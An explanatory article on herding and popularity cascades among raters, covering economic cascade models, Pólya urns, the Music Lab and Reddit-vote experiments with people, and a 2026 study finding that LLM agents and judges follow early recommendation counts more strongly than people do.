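# Herding and popularity cascades when AI systems rate other AI systems' outputs

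## How following earlier raters can make a poor output win

AI systems now grade, rank and recommend much of what other AI systems produce, and some of them can see earlier ratings when they do. Raters, whether people or AI systems, herd when they move towards earlier raters' choices and away from what they would have chosen alone. If this leads later raters to herd too, an output can win because it was ahead early, regardless of its quality. Economists explained one way this happens among people in the early 1990s, and most of their explanation also applies to AI systems.

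Suppose a company has an AI system draft an answer to a customer's question, and twenty other systems approve or reject the draft in turn. Each rater after the first sees the running score above the draft. All twenty approve it, and the answer goes into a library from which other systems copy. The final score would be the same whether all twenty judged the draft independently or only two did and the other eighteen followed the earlier approvals.

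The systems in this pipeline are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write, summarise and answer questions. An LLM becomes an agent when software lets it act over many steps, by searching, running code or casting votes. An LLM judge grades or compares outputs, usually those of other models. Companies use such judges to score outputs for training, moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another revision and arbitrate between agents, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). In AI-feedback training, developers train a model on preferences, scores or labels that AI systems produced, so a judge's error can pass into that model.

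A judge may see earlier ratings even if nobody decided to show them. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that a score can stay in the text that the next judge reads, as a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage, or the judge's own verdict from the previous round.

### Private signals and visible verdicts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's hint, sees that it cancels her own, and chooses A because of the 51% chance. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the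 same decision she did. The same reasoning leads everyone else to A, and their choices never reveal that 99 of the hints favoured B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They say an information cascade begins when a person's best action no longer depends on their own evidence. In their basic model, people adopt or reject a behaviour. The same model describes the approval pipeline if we replace people with raters and adoption with approval.

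An answer is equally likely to be good or bad. Each rater reads it and forms an impression, the private signal, which is right with probability p > 1/2. Given the answer's true quality, the impressions are independent. Raters see the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them. Each rater wants only to give the correct verdict, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first rater has only its own impression of the output, so its verdict follows that impression. The second rater can therefore infer the first rater's impression from the verdict. If its own impression agrees, it gives the same verdict. If its own impression disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and it chooses by coin flip.

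Suppose the first two raters approved an answer, and let p be 2/3. A good answer gets two opening approvals with probability 5/9 and a bad one with probability 2/9, so the odds that this answer is good are 5 to 2. An unfavourable impression from the third rater halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favour approval. The third rater therefore approves the answer whatever its own impression.

The fourth rater can work out that the third approval added no information. The odds are therefore still 5 to 2, and the fourth rater approves too, as does every rater after that. Two opening rejections lead every later rater to reject, by the same reasoning. If the first two verdicts split, they cancel, and the third rater is in the same position as the first. Only the lead matters, and once approvals outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse, every later rater follows the majority. Bikhchandani and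 colleagues point out that the difference between the two counts serves as well as the complete record. Raters therefore don't need to know who voted how, and a running tally is enough.

### How often the wrong verdict locks in

Take a good answer, and signals that are right two times in three. The first two raters both reject it if both form a bad impression, which has probability 1/9, or if the first does and the second, having formed a good one, loses the coin toss, which adds another 1/9. So a wrong cascade starts at once with probability 2/9. A correct one starts with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the verdicts split and the process begins again with the next pair. Of the pairs that settle the matter, then, two in seven settle it wrongly. For any p the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is

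(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which at p = 2/3 gives 2/7, or about 29%. The sequence does not stay open for long, either. The chance that ten raters have passed without a cascade is (2/9)⁵, about one in 1,800.

A single rater working alone errs 33% of the time. A queue of such raters, each seeing the earlier verdicts, improves on that by less than five percentage points, however long it is. If 101 equally accurate raters instead vote without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The queue's error rate is roughly a thousand times higher because its later raters follow the earlier verdicts, so their own impressions are never counted.

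Even when each rater's own impression is right with probability p = 0.9, a wrong cascade happens about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the order in which impressions happen to arrive. If two favourable impressions are followed by two unfavourable ones, every rater approves, but if the same four arrive in reverse order, every rater rejects.

These cascades are brittle. A thousand approvals in a cascade contain no more evidence than the first two, and raters who understand this will change course after a small amount of new public evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, for p = 0.75 and a sequence of 1,000 people, the correct cascade prevails 81% of the time without public information. This rises to 86% if, on average, one additional signal, no more accurate than any individual's, becomes public during the sequence, and to 98% with ten such signals. But this correction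 depends on raters discounting the crowd properly, and nothing in the model guarantees that an LLM judge will. A rater that treats a thousand approvals as a thousand independent opinions would need overwhelming evidence to dissent.

Cascades also depend on verdicts being coarse. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that when people can choose from a continuous range and adjust their choice to small changes in evidence, each choice still reveals something and no cascade forms. A judge that passes on a score of 7.3 out of 10 therefore reveals more of its own impression than one that passes on "approve". Adding a grade or two may not be enough, though, and can do harm. In the survey's example, each rater's impression is right with probability 0.7, and the penalty for a mistake grows with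 the square of its size. If raters have a middle grade as well as the two extremes, the first rater picks the middle whatever its impression, because the expected penalty is 0.25, against 0.30 for the extreme that matches its impression. Later raters learn nothing from that choice, so they all pick the middle too.

### Sensible for one rater, costly for the rest

This can happen even when every rater acts sensibly. The third rater is right to approve despite a bad impression, because the odds are 5 to 4 in favour. But that approval gives the fourth rater no information, whereas a rejection based on the third rater's own impression would have. A person who joins the crowd benefits from its information but adds none, which Banerjee calls the herd externality. In the restaurant example, a second diner who always followed her own hint would have led the third diner and everyone after to choose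 B.

A group can be better off if some of its members have less information. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. The early choices would then be independent, so everyone later could learn from them. In a large enough population nearly everybody gains, even though each of the first few would have preferred to see the others' choices.

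The same reasoning is an argument against letting the best judge go first. If the first rater is even slightly more accurate than the others, and the others know it, the second rater defers at once and so does everyone after, so the final verdict depends only on the first rater's impression. When signals are right about two times in three, making the first rater slightly more accurate raises the error rate from 29% to roughly 33%. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old precaution against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior.

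### Two equal answers and an urn

The cascade model assumes that raters reason a good deal, but early luck also decides the outcome in the Pólya urn, a probability model from the 1920s that assumes no reasoning at all. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The colours stand for two equally good answers, and the balls stand for approvals. The chance that a new rater backs an answer equals that answer's current share of the approvals. The first rater is as likely to back red as black. If the first rater backs red, the second has a two in three chance of doing the same, and if the second also backs red, the third has a three in four chance. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the shares less, so they settle down. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle,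 2007) gives the classic result that red's final share is random and uniform between 0 and 1, so a split of 95 to 5 is as likely as an even one. In half of all runs, therefore, one answer ends with at least three times as many approvals as the other, and in a fifth of all runs one answer gets more than 90% of them.

This is cumulative advantage in its purest form, a feedback loop in which an early lead attracts more approval and so grows. It can produce a popularity cascade without any information cascade. An observer who saw only the final count would find many approvals and a steady share, and would take the result for a firm preference.

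How much of an early lead persists depends on how strongly raters respond to it. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the colour not drawn. Pemantle reports that the shares then always return to one half eventually, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But with numbers that lopsided, a million draws remove only a few per cent of an early imbalance, so no real pipeline would run long enough to correct it.

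Stronger feedback than Pólya's can produce a complete takeover. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains that if a colour's weight in the draw grows fast enough with its count, for example as the square, only one colour is drawn from some point on. If the weight grows more slowly than the count, for example as the square root, the shares even out. A sharp threshold can separate the two kinds of outcome. In one case from *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), each newcomer consults three earlier choices, follows their majority with probability p, and goes against it otherwise. Up to p = 5/6, the population drifts back to an even split. Above that, one side keeps a lasting majority, which is about 85% at p = 0.9. A measured tendency to follow the crowd does not by itself establish that early leads will last, because that also depends on how strong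 the tendency is and what counteracts it.

### What would count as evidence

Several different things can make a row of AI judges agree on a poor answer, and the experiments needed to detect them differ.

Anchoring is the pull of a displayed number or verdict on the next judgement. It requires only one judge and one number, and researchers can test for it by assigning the number at random. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached random low prior scores to fixed texts and compared the results with judgements of the same texts without those scores. Seven of the eight LLM judges gave lower marks on average when shown the low scores. Text quality cannot explain the shift, because the scores had no connection with the texts. But the researchers did not tell the judges that the scores were random, so the shift could reflect either a crude bias or reasonable deference to what looked like a real evaluation.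 Both would make the ratings less independent.

To show herding, an experiment needs an independent condition, in which raters see no prior ratings. An item's share of approval in that condition is called its intrinsic appeal and serves as a stand-in for quality. Agreement alone isn't enough to show herding, although economists often use "herd" for any lasting uniformity of behaviour, because raters who could all see everyone's evidence would also end up agreeing, on the correct choice. Showing an information cascade, a narrower claim, requires testing whether a rater's verdict still changes when its own evidence does.

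In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) stress that social influence can produce a popularity cascade only when raters' own choices become the signal that later raters see. A fixed message that "most people prefer answer A" can reveal susceptibility to influence, but it can't test for a cascade because raters' choices don't change the message. The direct test is to run several copies of the same process, called influence worlds, which each start from zero and show raters only their own counts. If early luck matters, different items win in different worlds. This effect is measured by unpredictability, the average difference in an item's share of approval between worlds. Some difference arises by chance even among raters who see no counts, so Hashemi and colleagues set a baseline by randomly splitting their independent raters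 into groups the size of an influence world. They also test for self-correction, the return of popularity towards the independent ranking, by checking whether the later half of the recommendations follows that ranking more closely than the earlier half.

Judges that learned from similar data can make the same mistake even when they can't see each other's ratings. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a ten-judge panel was equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not get rid of the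 shared errors.

These figures qualify the comparison with 101 independent raters. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between them. With r at 0.39, a panel of 101 is worth about two and a half independent votes, and adding more judges barely raises that number. Hiding the running score from LLM judges would preserve whatever independent information they have, but that may be much less than one would expect from the size of the panel.

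Repeated runs help to distinguish correlated error from a popularity cascade. Judges with a shared blind spot pick the same poor answer every time, whether or not they see the counts, while a cascade that starts from luck produces different winners in different runs. The two are harder to separate when they combine. If all the judges slightly favour the same poor answer, it tends to take the early lead in every run, and the visible counts enlarge that lead. Because the winner then varies little between runs, only a comparison with the independent condition would show how much of the winning margin came from the counts.

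## The human experiments: Music Lab and randomised votes

The method of comparing an independent condition with several influence worlds comes from Music Lab, an online experiment with pop songs that researchers at Columbia University ran in 2004 and 2005. Hit songs do many times better than average ones, which suggests that they are much better songs, yet experts regularly fail to predict them. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) proposed that both facts could arise if people influence one another's choices. Nobody can rerun a real market to see whether the same song wins again, so the researchers built a small market and ran many copies of it.

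The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers, saw a menu of 48 songs by obscure bands. When they clicked on a title, they heard the song, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. About 5,700 others were randomly assigned to one of eight influence worlds, where they also saw that world's download counts. Each person could add at most one to a song's count.

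Participants in the first experiment saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, they saw a single column, and in the influence worlds the most downloaded song came first. The researchers intended the sorted list to influence participants more strongly than the grid. The participants were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% female in the second, though the researchers doubted that this difference had much effect on the results.

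### Inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues needed one measure of how unequal success was within a world and another of how much it varied between worlds. Both start from a song's market share *m*, its fraction of all downloads in a world. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. For *S* songs it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S,

which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song out of many takes everything. Suppose three songs have 60%, 30% and 10% of the downloads. The differences between them are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 2/6, or 0.33. If one of the three songs had all the downloads, G would be 0.67, the highest value possible with three songs.

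To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the difference in a song's share over every pair of worlds, and then averaged the results over all the songs. Suppose the two leading songs trade places in a second world, so the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and unpredictability is their average, 0.2. The Gini coefficient is 0.33 in both worlds, so comparing it would not show that a different song had won.

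Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the values from the original experiments:

| Experiment | Gini, independent | Gini, with counts | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Sorted list | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

All sixteen influence worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. Hashemi and colleagues recomputed the increases in inequality from the original data and got the same 0.31 for the list, but 0.15 rather than 0.10 for the grid. The unpredictability values are small in absolute terms because 48 songs divide the market, so the average share is only about 2%. In the list experiment, a song's share differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average, or about 60% of the average share. The difference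 between two random halves of the independent group was about 20% of the average share.

A song's intrinsic appeal still affected its success. Songs at the top of the independent ranking seldom flopped and songs at the bottom seldom became hits, but a song in the middle could end up almost anywhere in the popularity ranking.

### Choosing what to hear

Participants listened to fewer than four songs on average, and half listened to no more than one, so they could not judge most of the songs. Krumme and colleagues therefore separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. In their model, a relative of the Pólya urn, download counts and screen position affect only which song a person plays. Whether the person then downloads it depends on the song alone. For the list experiment, the model gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 0.012, very close to the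 observed values.

Krumme and colleagues concluded that other people's downloads changed what participants tried but had no direct effect on what they liked. The close fit shows that an influence on sampling alone could produce the results. It is weaker evidence that the counts did not affect the decision to download, because the researchers tuned the strength of the social signal to match the same results. If the conclusion is right, Music Lab is a better guide to AI systems that choose which items to open, such as recommenders, than to a judge that must read and score whatever it receives.

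Even in the independent condition, where the order was random, people clicked more often on songs near the top of the list. Some of the extra inequality in the sorted worlds may therefore come from people's reluctance to scroll rather than from their response to the counts.

### Turning the ranking upside down

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They let the download counts build up as usual and then, in two worlds, inverted the ranking. The most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs.

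For most songs, the false popularity became real over time as later participants acted on it, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. Fewer downloads would be expected if the false counts led people to play worse songs and then not download them.

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyses the experiment and gives a more hopeful picture. The swap had put the song with less intrinsic appeal ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the false lead shrank in both worlds. The top song had moved to the bottom of the list, where participants had to scroll to find it. Yet in the second half of the period after the swap, it got 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song that had taken its place, and 99 against 58 in the other.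 The experiment ended while the better songs were still gaining.

The two accounts are compatible, since a false lead can bring a weak song extra downloads and still shrink as more people arrive. The damage then depends on when somebody stops the process and picks the winner. A correction that needs several hundred participants would be of little use to a company that selects an answer after twenty ratings.

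### The test of self-correction

Van de Rijt's explanation compares an option's share of the choices so far with the probability that the next person chooses it. Suppose option A is worse than option B but has most of the choices. A's share holds up only if that probability is at least as high as the share. In his example, 15% of people would choose A without knowing what others chose, but by chance 95% of the early choosers took it. If later people settle halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, they choose A 55% of the time. They are herding, but 55% is less than 95%, so A's share falls. When it reaches 75%, they choose A only 45% of the time, and B begins to catch up. The Pólya urn is the borderline case, in which the probability of choosing A equals A's share.

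Van de Rijt introduced the test of self-correction that compares the two halves of a world, and applied it to Music Lab. For each half of the downloads, he calculated the rank correlation between the songs' download ranking and the independent ranking. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The correlation was higher in the second half in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. Hashemi and colleagues, who repeated the test, report that the average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the grid experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the list experiment. The exception was a list world where the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In that world, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the song that came first in every other world.

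Even people who ignored the counts would not produce a correlation of 1, because a few hundred downloads spread over 48 songs make a noisy ranking. Van de Rijt estimated a realistic ceiling by drawing samples of the same size from the independent downloads. For the second half, this ceiling was 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the list experiment. The grid worlds had almost reached their ceiling, while the list worlds were about 0.09 short.

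The counts may even have helped with the correction. Van de Rijt suggests that the first arrivals, with 48 unknown titles and no guide, missed many of the best songs. Later participants could use the counts to find songs that others had liked, which tended to be good.

Early choices persisted more strongly when songs appeared in a sorted list than in a grid. Hashemi and colleagues correlated songs' market shares among the first 30 participants in each world with their shares among everyone who came later. In the grid worlds this correlation was 0.316, well below the 0.740 correlation between a song's share in the influence worlds and its intrinsic appeal. In the list worlds the early-share correlation was the higher of the two, at 0.723 compared with 0.557 for intrinsic appeal.

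Even in a corrected ranking, the best song may win by far more than it would have if people had chosen independently. Van de Rijt accepts that this happened in Music Lab, and the exaggeration may last. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the list experiment to 100,000 listens, 40 times its real length, unpredictability fell only to 0.0083, whereas it fell almost to zero without visible counts.

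### Longer runs and restricted choices

Music Lab ended too early to show where popularity in its worlds would have settled, so van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices, each between two options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music or fictional election candidates. In each pair, between 31% and 41% of an independent group preferred option A. Participants in the main condition saw counts that began with a false lead for A of roughly 93% to 7%.

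The first 100 people chose A about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. After that, B received most of the choices in every pair and eventually overtook A in all seven. Over the whole run, A's share of the participants' choices was never more than 4.5 percentage points above its share in the independent group.

The result changed when popularity also limited what people could choose. In another condition, each participant could pick only from the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded A automatically. The worse option kept its majority in two of the seven pairs (the election and a choice between environmental proposals). Van de Rijt concludes that a poor option's lasting dominance usually comes from barriers to trying the alternatives and seldom from people's urge to copy. A system that passes only the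 current leaders to the next stage creates that kind of barrier.

People also resist the crowd in laboratory versions of the cascade model. In one experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, each participant saw all the earlier guesses and a ball drawn from one of two urns, then guessed which urn it came from. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong. When 64% were wrong, 57% did. Even though they earned money for correct answers, participants gave their own evidence more weight than they should have under the theory. This kept wrong majorities from sustaining themselves.

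### One arbitrary vote

In Music Lab, early leads arose by chance, but in *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor created them deliberately on a working news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments a first vote, either up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an up vote, 1,942 received a down vote and 95,290 received neither.

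A false up vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the final score by 25% on average. MIT News reports that comments given a false up vote were 30% more likely than untreated ones to end with a very high score. The forum post *Meta* quotes the paper's finding that these comments did not attract significantly more or fewer down votes than usual.

A false down vote had no lasting effect on a comment's average score. It led to extra down votes and a larger number of extra up votes, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a 2016 review. The final score was slightly higher than for untreated comments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

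Muchnik and colleagues explain the asymmetry by a mixture of changed opinions, higher turnout and the site's general habit of voting up. As an invented example, suppose an untreated comment gets 10 up votes and 2 down votes, for a score of 8, and a false vote of either kind draws two more voters. After a false up vote, the count might be 12 up and 2 down, for a score of 10. After a false down vote, it might be 11 up and 3 down, again for a score of 8. Opinion moved towards the false vote in both cases, but after the false down vote the additional up vote cancelled the additional down vote, so the score did not change.

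The false votes might also have changed who voted, for instance if a false up vote attracted only people who usually vote up. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, says in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they found little evidence of this. They did find that the same groups of users changed the proportion of up votes they gave, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Taylor also says that some people followed a down vote while others corrected it. These opposite reactions offset each other in the average, so an experiment that measured only final scores would have missed this influence.

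Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry might reflect a positive bias on this site. If so, raters who reject most of what they see might correct false praise and let false criticism build up. Within the site, false up votes led to herding in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Because each comment had only one voting history, the experiment could not show how often a worse comment overtook a better one.

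### When popularity shapes what people make

In all these experiments, the items stayed the same while their ratings changed. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 people both chose items and made new ones. Each of 128 separate markets began with one 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image. A participant looked at up to twelve of the most recent images, picked one, changed 1 to 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market. Another participant then did the same, and so on for 60 rounds.

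In half of the markets, participants also saw how often their predecessors had picked each image. Every such market had a twin that started from the same image but showed no counts. All participants aimed to make an image that later participants would pick.

Visible counts made success more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.61 without counts. They also made the images in a market more alike and slowed the market's movement away from its early images. A statistical model of the choices suggests that many people who saw counts picked one of the most popular images, mostly in place of picking at random. Choices based on the images themselves were about as common as in the markets without counts.

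Participants who saw the counts also altered fewer pixels. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending a pattern already in it were 18% higher. The counts may have made people more cautious, or popular images may lend themselves to smaller changes. Gautheron and colleagues say further experiments are needed to distinguish these explanations.

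A separate group of people rated images from markets with visible counts as less beautiful and less creative over roughly the first 48 rounds. In the last dozen rounds this gap narrowed and may have reversed, although the reversal was not statistically significant. Gautheron and colleagues suggest this may be because most changes improve a poor image but make a good one worse. Large changes are therefore useful early on, so copying popular images with small edits would slow progress at first but protect good work later.

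## Music Lab repeated with thirteen language models

In 2026, Hashemi and colleagues at Cornell University rebuilt Music Lab with AI agents in place of listeners. Each agent read the lyrics of a few songs and decided which to recommend. Most agents first saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The team ran the experiment once with each of thirteen models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

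The researchers used 48 newly generated songs, with titles such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Cactus in the Rain" and lyrics of about 150 words. They couldn't reuse the Music Lab songs because a model might have learned from its training data which ones people liked. The agents got only the lyrics, because few models accept audio and those that do may not make much use of it. Hashemi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of five such models did about as well when noise or an unrelated track replaced the right one.

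### One agent's turn

The researchers gave each agent a persona with two favourite genres from a list of 15 and an age, gender and country chosen to resemble those of Music Lab's participants. A prompt might describe a 17-year-old girl from Canada whose favourite music is folk and who also enjoys jazz. Without these personas, every agent in a population would have been the same model answering the same question, and their choices would have varied only through randomness in the model's output.

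The agent first sees the 48 titles, each with its number of recommendations so far, and picks four songs to read based only on this information and its persona. It then receives the lyrics to those songs, with the counts shown again, and answers yes or no to recommending each one. It may recommend any number of the four, including none. The software adds each yes to the counts, and the next agent, with a different persona, sees the updated numbers. Every agent takes one turn. Agents never talk to one another or see the reasons for earlier recommendations.

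For each model, 1,440 agents worked in the independent condition and 11,520 worked in 16 influence worlds. Each influence world had 720 agents, about the size of a world in Music Lab. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw the counts, but each agent got the titles in a new random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, agents saw the counts and got the titles in order of popularity. Each model had 17 worlds and 12,960 agents in total, which comes to 168,480 agents across all thirteen models.

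### Distance from the independent result

If the counts lift the same weak song to the top of every world, neither unpredictability nor the Gini coefficient need change. To detect a shift like this, Hashemi and colleagues compared each influence world with the independent condition, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Here pᵢ is song i's share of the recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ is its share in the independent condition. Each song adds to D if its share is larger in the influence world and subtracts from D if its share is smaller. Because the formula weights each song by its share in the influence world, the gains outweigh the losses unless the two sets of shares are identical, in which case D is 0.

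Suppose three songs have independent shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first two swap shares in an influence world. The first song contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or −0.21, the second contributes 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.42, and the third contributes nothing, so D is 0.21. If the first and third songs swap shares instead, D is 0.90. The Gini coefficient is 0.33 before and after either swap.

D would be infinite if any song got no recommendations in the independent condition but at least one under influence. To prevent this, the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count in both conditions before calculating the shares.

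Under strong influence, the average divergence across the thirteen models was 1.19, about four times the figure for people in Music Lab. Under weak influence, it was about nine times the human figure. If all 48 songs were equally popular without counts, spreading the recommendations evenly over only about 15 of them would give a divergence of 1.19. Every model moved significantly away from its own independent result, even when the titles were in random order.

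Different songs also won in different worlds. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds of the same model by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the average share of 2.1%. About 57% of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs to match another world's shares, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent agents and about 31% for two worlds in Music Lab's list experiment.

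The results for inequality are more mixed. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were much more unequal than people's choices, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.446 against 0.187. One likely reason is that agents running on the same model share many tastes, whatever their personas. People in Music Lab also tended to click on songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, which would have spread their choices more evenly.

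Hashemi and colleagues therefore compared the increases from each population's own starting point. They separated five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from eight that answer directly.

| Population | Gini increase, weak influence | Gini increase, strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning models | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.34 | 0.44 |

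Visible counts thus increased inequality less among reasoning models than among people. GPT-5 nano was the only model for which weak influence did not increase inequality.

### How fair the human comparison is

The multiples of nine and four come from comparing two different experiments. People listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read exactly four lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from the models.

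The larger multiple may also be inflated by a difference in layout. In Music Lab's weak-influence experiment, people saw the songs in a grid, whereas the agents saw a list. A grid may make the counts less noticeable or encourage people to browse more, and either would reduce the human figure.

Under strong influence, people and models both saw a sorted list, but the bias there is probably in the opposite direction. People's preference for the top of a list, which most models barely shared, may have inflated the human figure, which would make the fourfold gap an underestimate.

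None of this affects comparisons among the thirteen models, since all of them had the same songs, prompts and conditions.

### Early leads that did not fade

Nearly all of Music Lab's influence worlds corrected themselves to some extent, but Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent self-correction among the models. Some of the models' worlds moved closer to the independent ranking, others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

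The result matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5's recommendations under social influence stayed close to those it made independently, so there was little to correct. In several weaker models, popularity under strong influence was almost unrelated to intrinsic appeal, and increasing the number of agents to 720 did not restore the relationship.

A longer run might have done so. In van de Rijt's longer human experiment, the better option always eventually overtook a false lead when people could choose freely, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a later recovery. But by the end of their runs, the differences between worlds had generally levelled off or begun to shrink, while the distance from the independent result persisted, as a lucky split persists in a Pólya urn.

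### The first thirty agents

If early luck determines the outcome, the first few choices in a world should predict the later ones better than the songs' intrinsic appeal does. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used this test on political opinions. In one experiment, 2,271 Americans, recruited equally from Democrats and Republicans, agreed or disagreed with 20 statements about unfamiliar issues. In eight of ten worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

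On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The gap between the parties among the first ten respondents correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without influence correlated at only 0.18 with the outcome.

Hashemi, Macy and colleagues adapted the test to songs. The table shows how closely songs' shares among the first 30 agents in a world correlate with their shares among the other 690, and how closely their shares under influence correlate with their intrinsic appeal. It also gives each model's score on an index of general capability (higher is more capable).

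| Population | Reasoning model | Capability score | Weak: appeal | Weak: first 30 | Strong: appeal | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 48 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 39 | 0.860 | 0.889 | 0.831 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 35 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 24 | 0.812 | 0.870 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 21 | 0.375 | 0.758 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
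| GPT-5 nano | yes | 19 | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 0.672 | 0.888 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | no | 14 | 0.365 | 0.972 | 0.151 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 7 | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 7 | 0.341 | 0.979 | 0.177 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 6 | 0.684 | 0.866 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
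| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| People in Music Lab | – | – | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |

The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B under strong influence. The first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the shares among the next 690 agents, while intrinsic appeal had a correlation of only 0.118 with the final shares. Squaring these correlations shows that early choices could account for over 99% of the variation in later shares, and appeal for about 1% of the variation in final shares.

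A high correlation with the early choices can occur without herding. If all the agents liked the same songs, the first 30 agents' choices would predict the rest even with the counts hidden. Shared taste may explain much of the result for GPT-5, whose correlations under strong influence were 0.889 for early choices and 0.815 for appeal. The gap between the two correlations is more informative, and under strong influence it averaged 0.60 for non-reasoning models and 0.19 for reasoning models.

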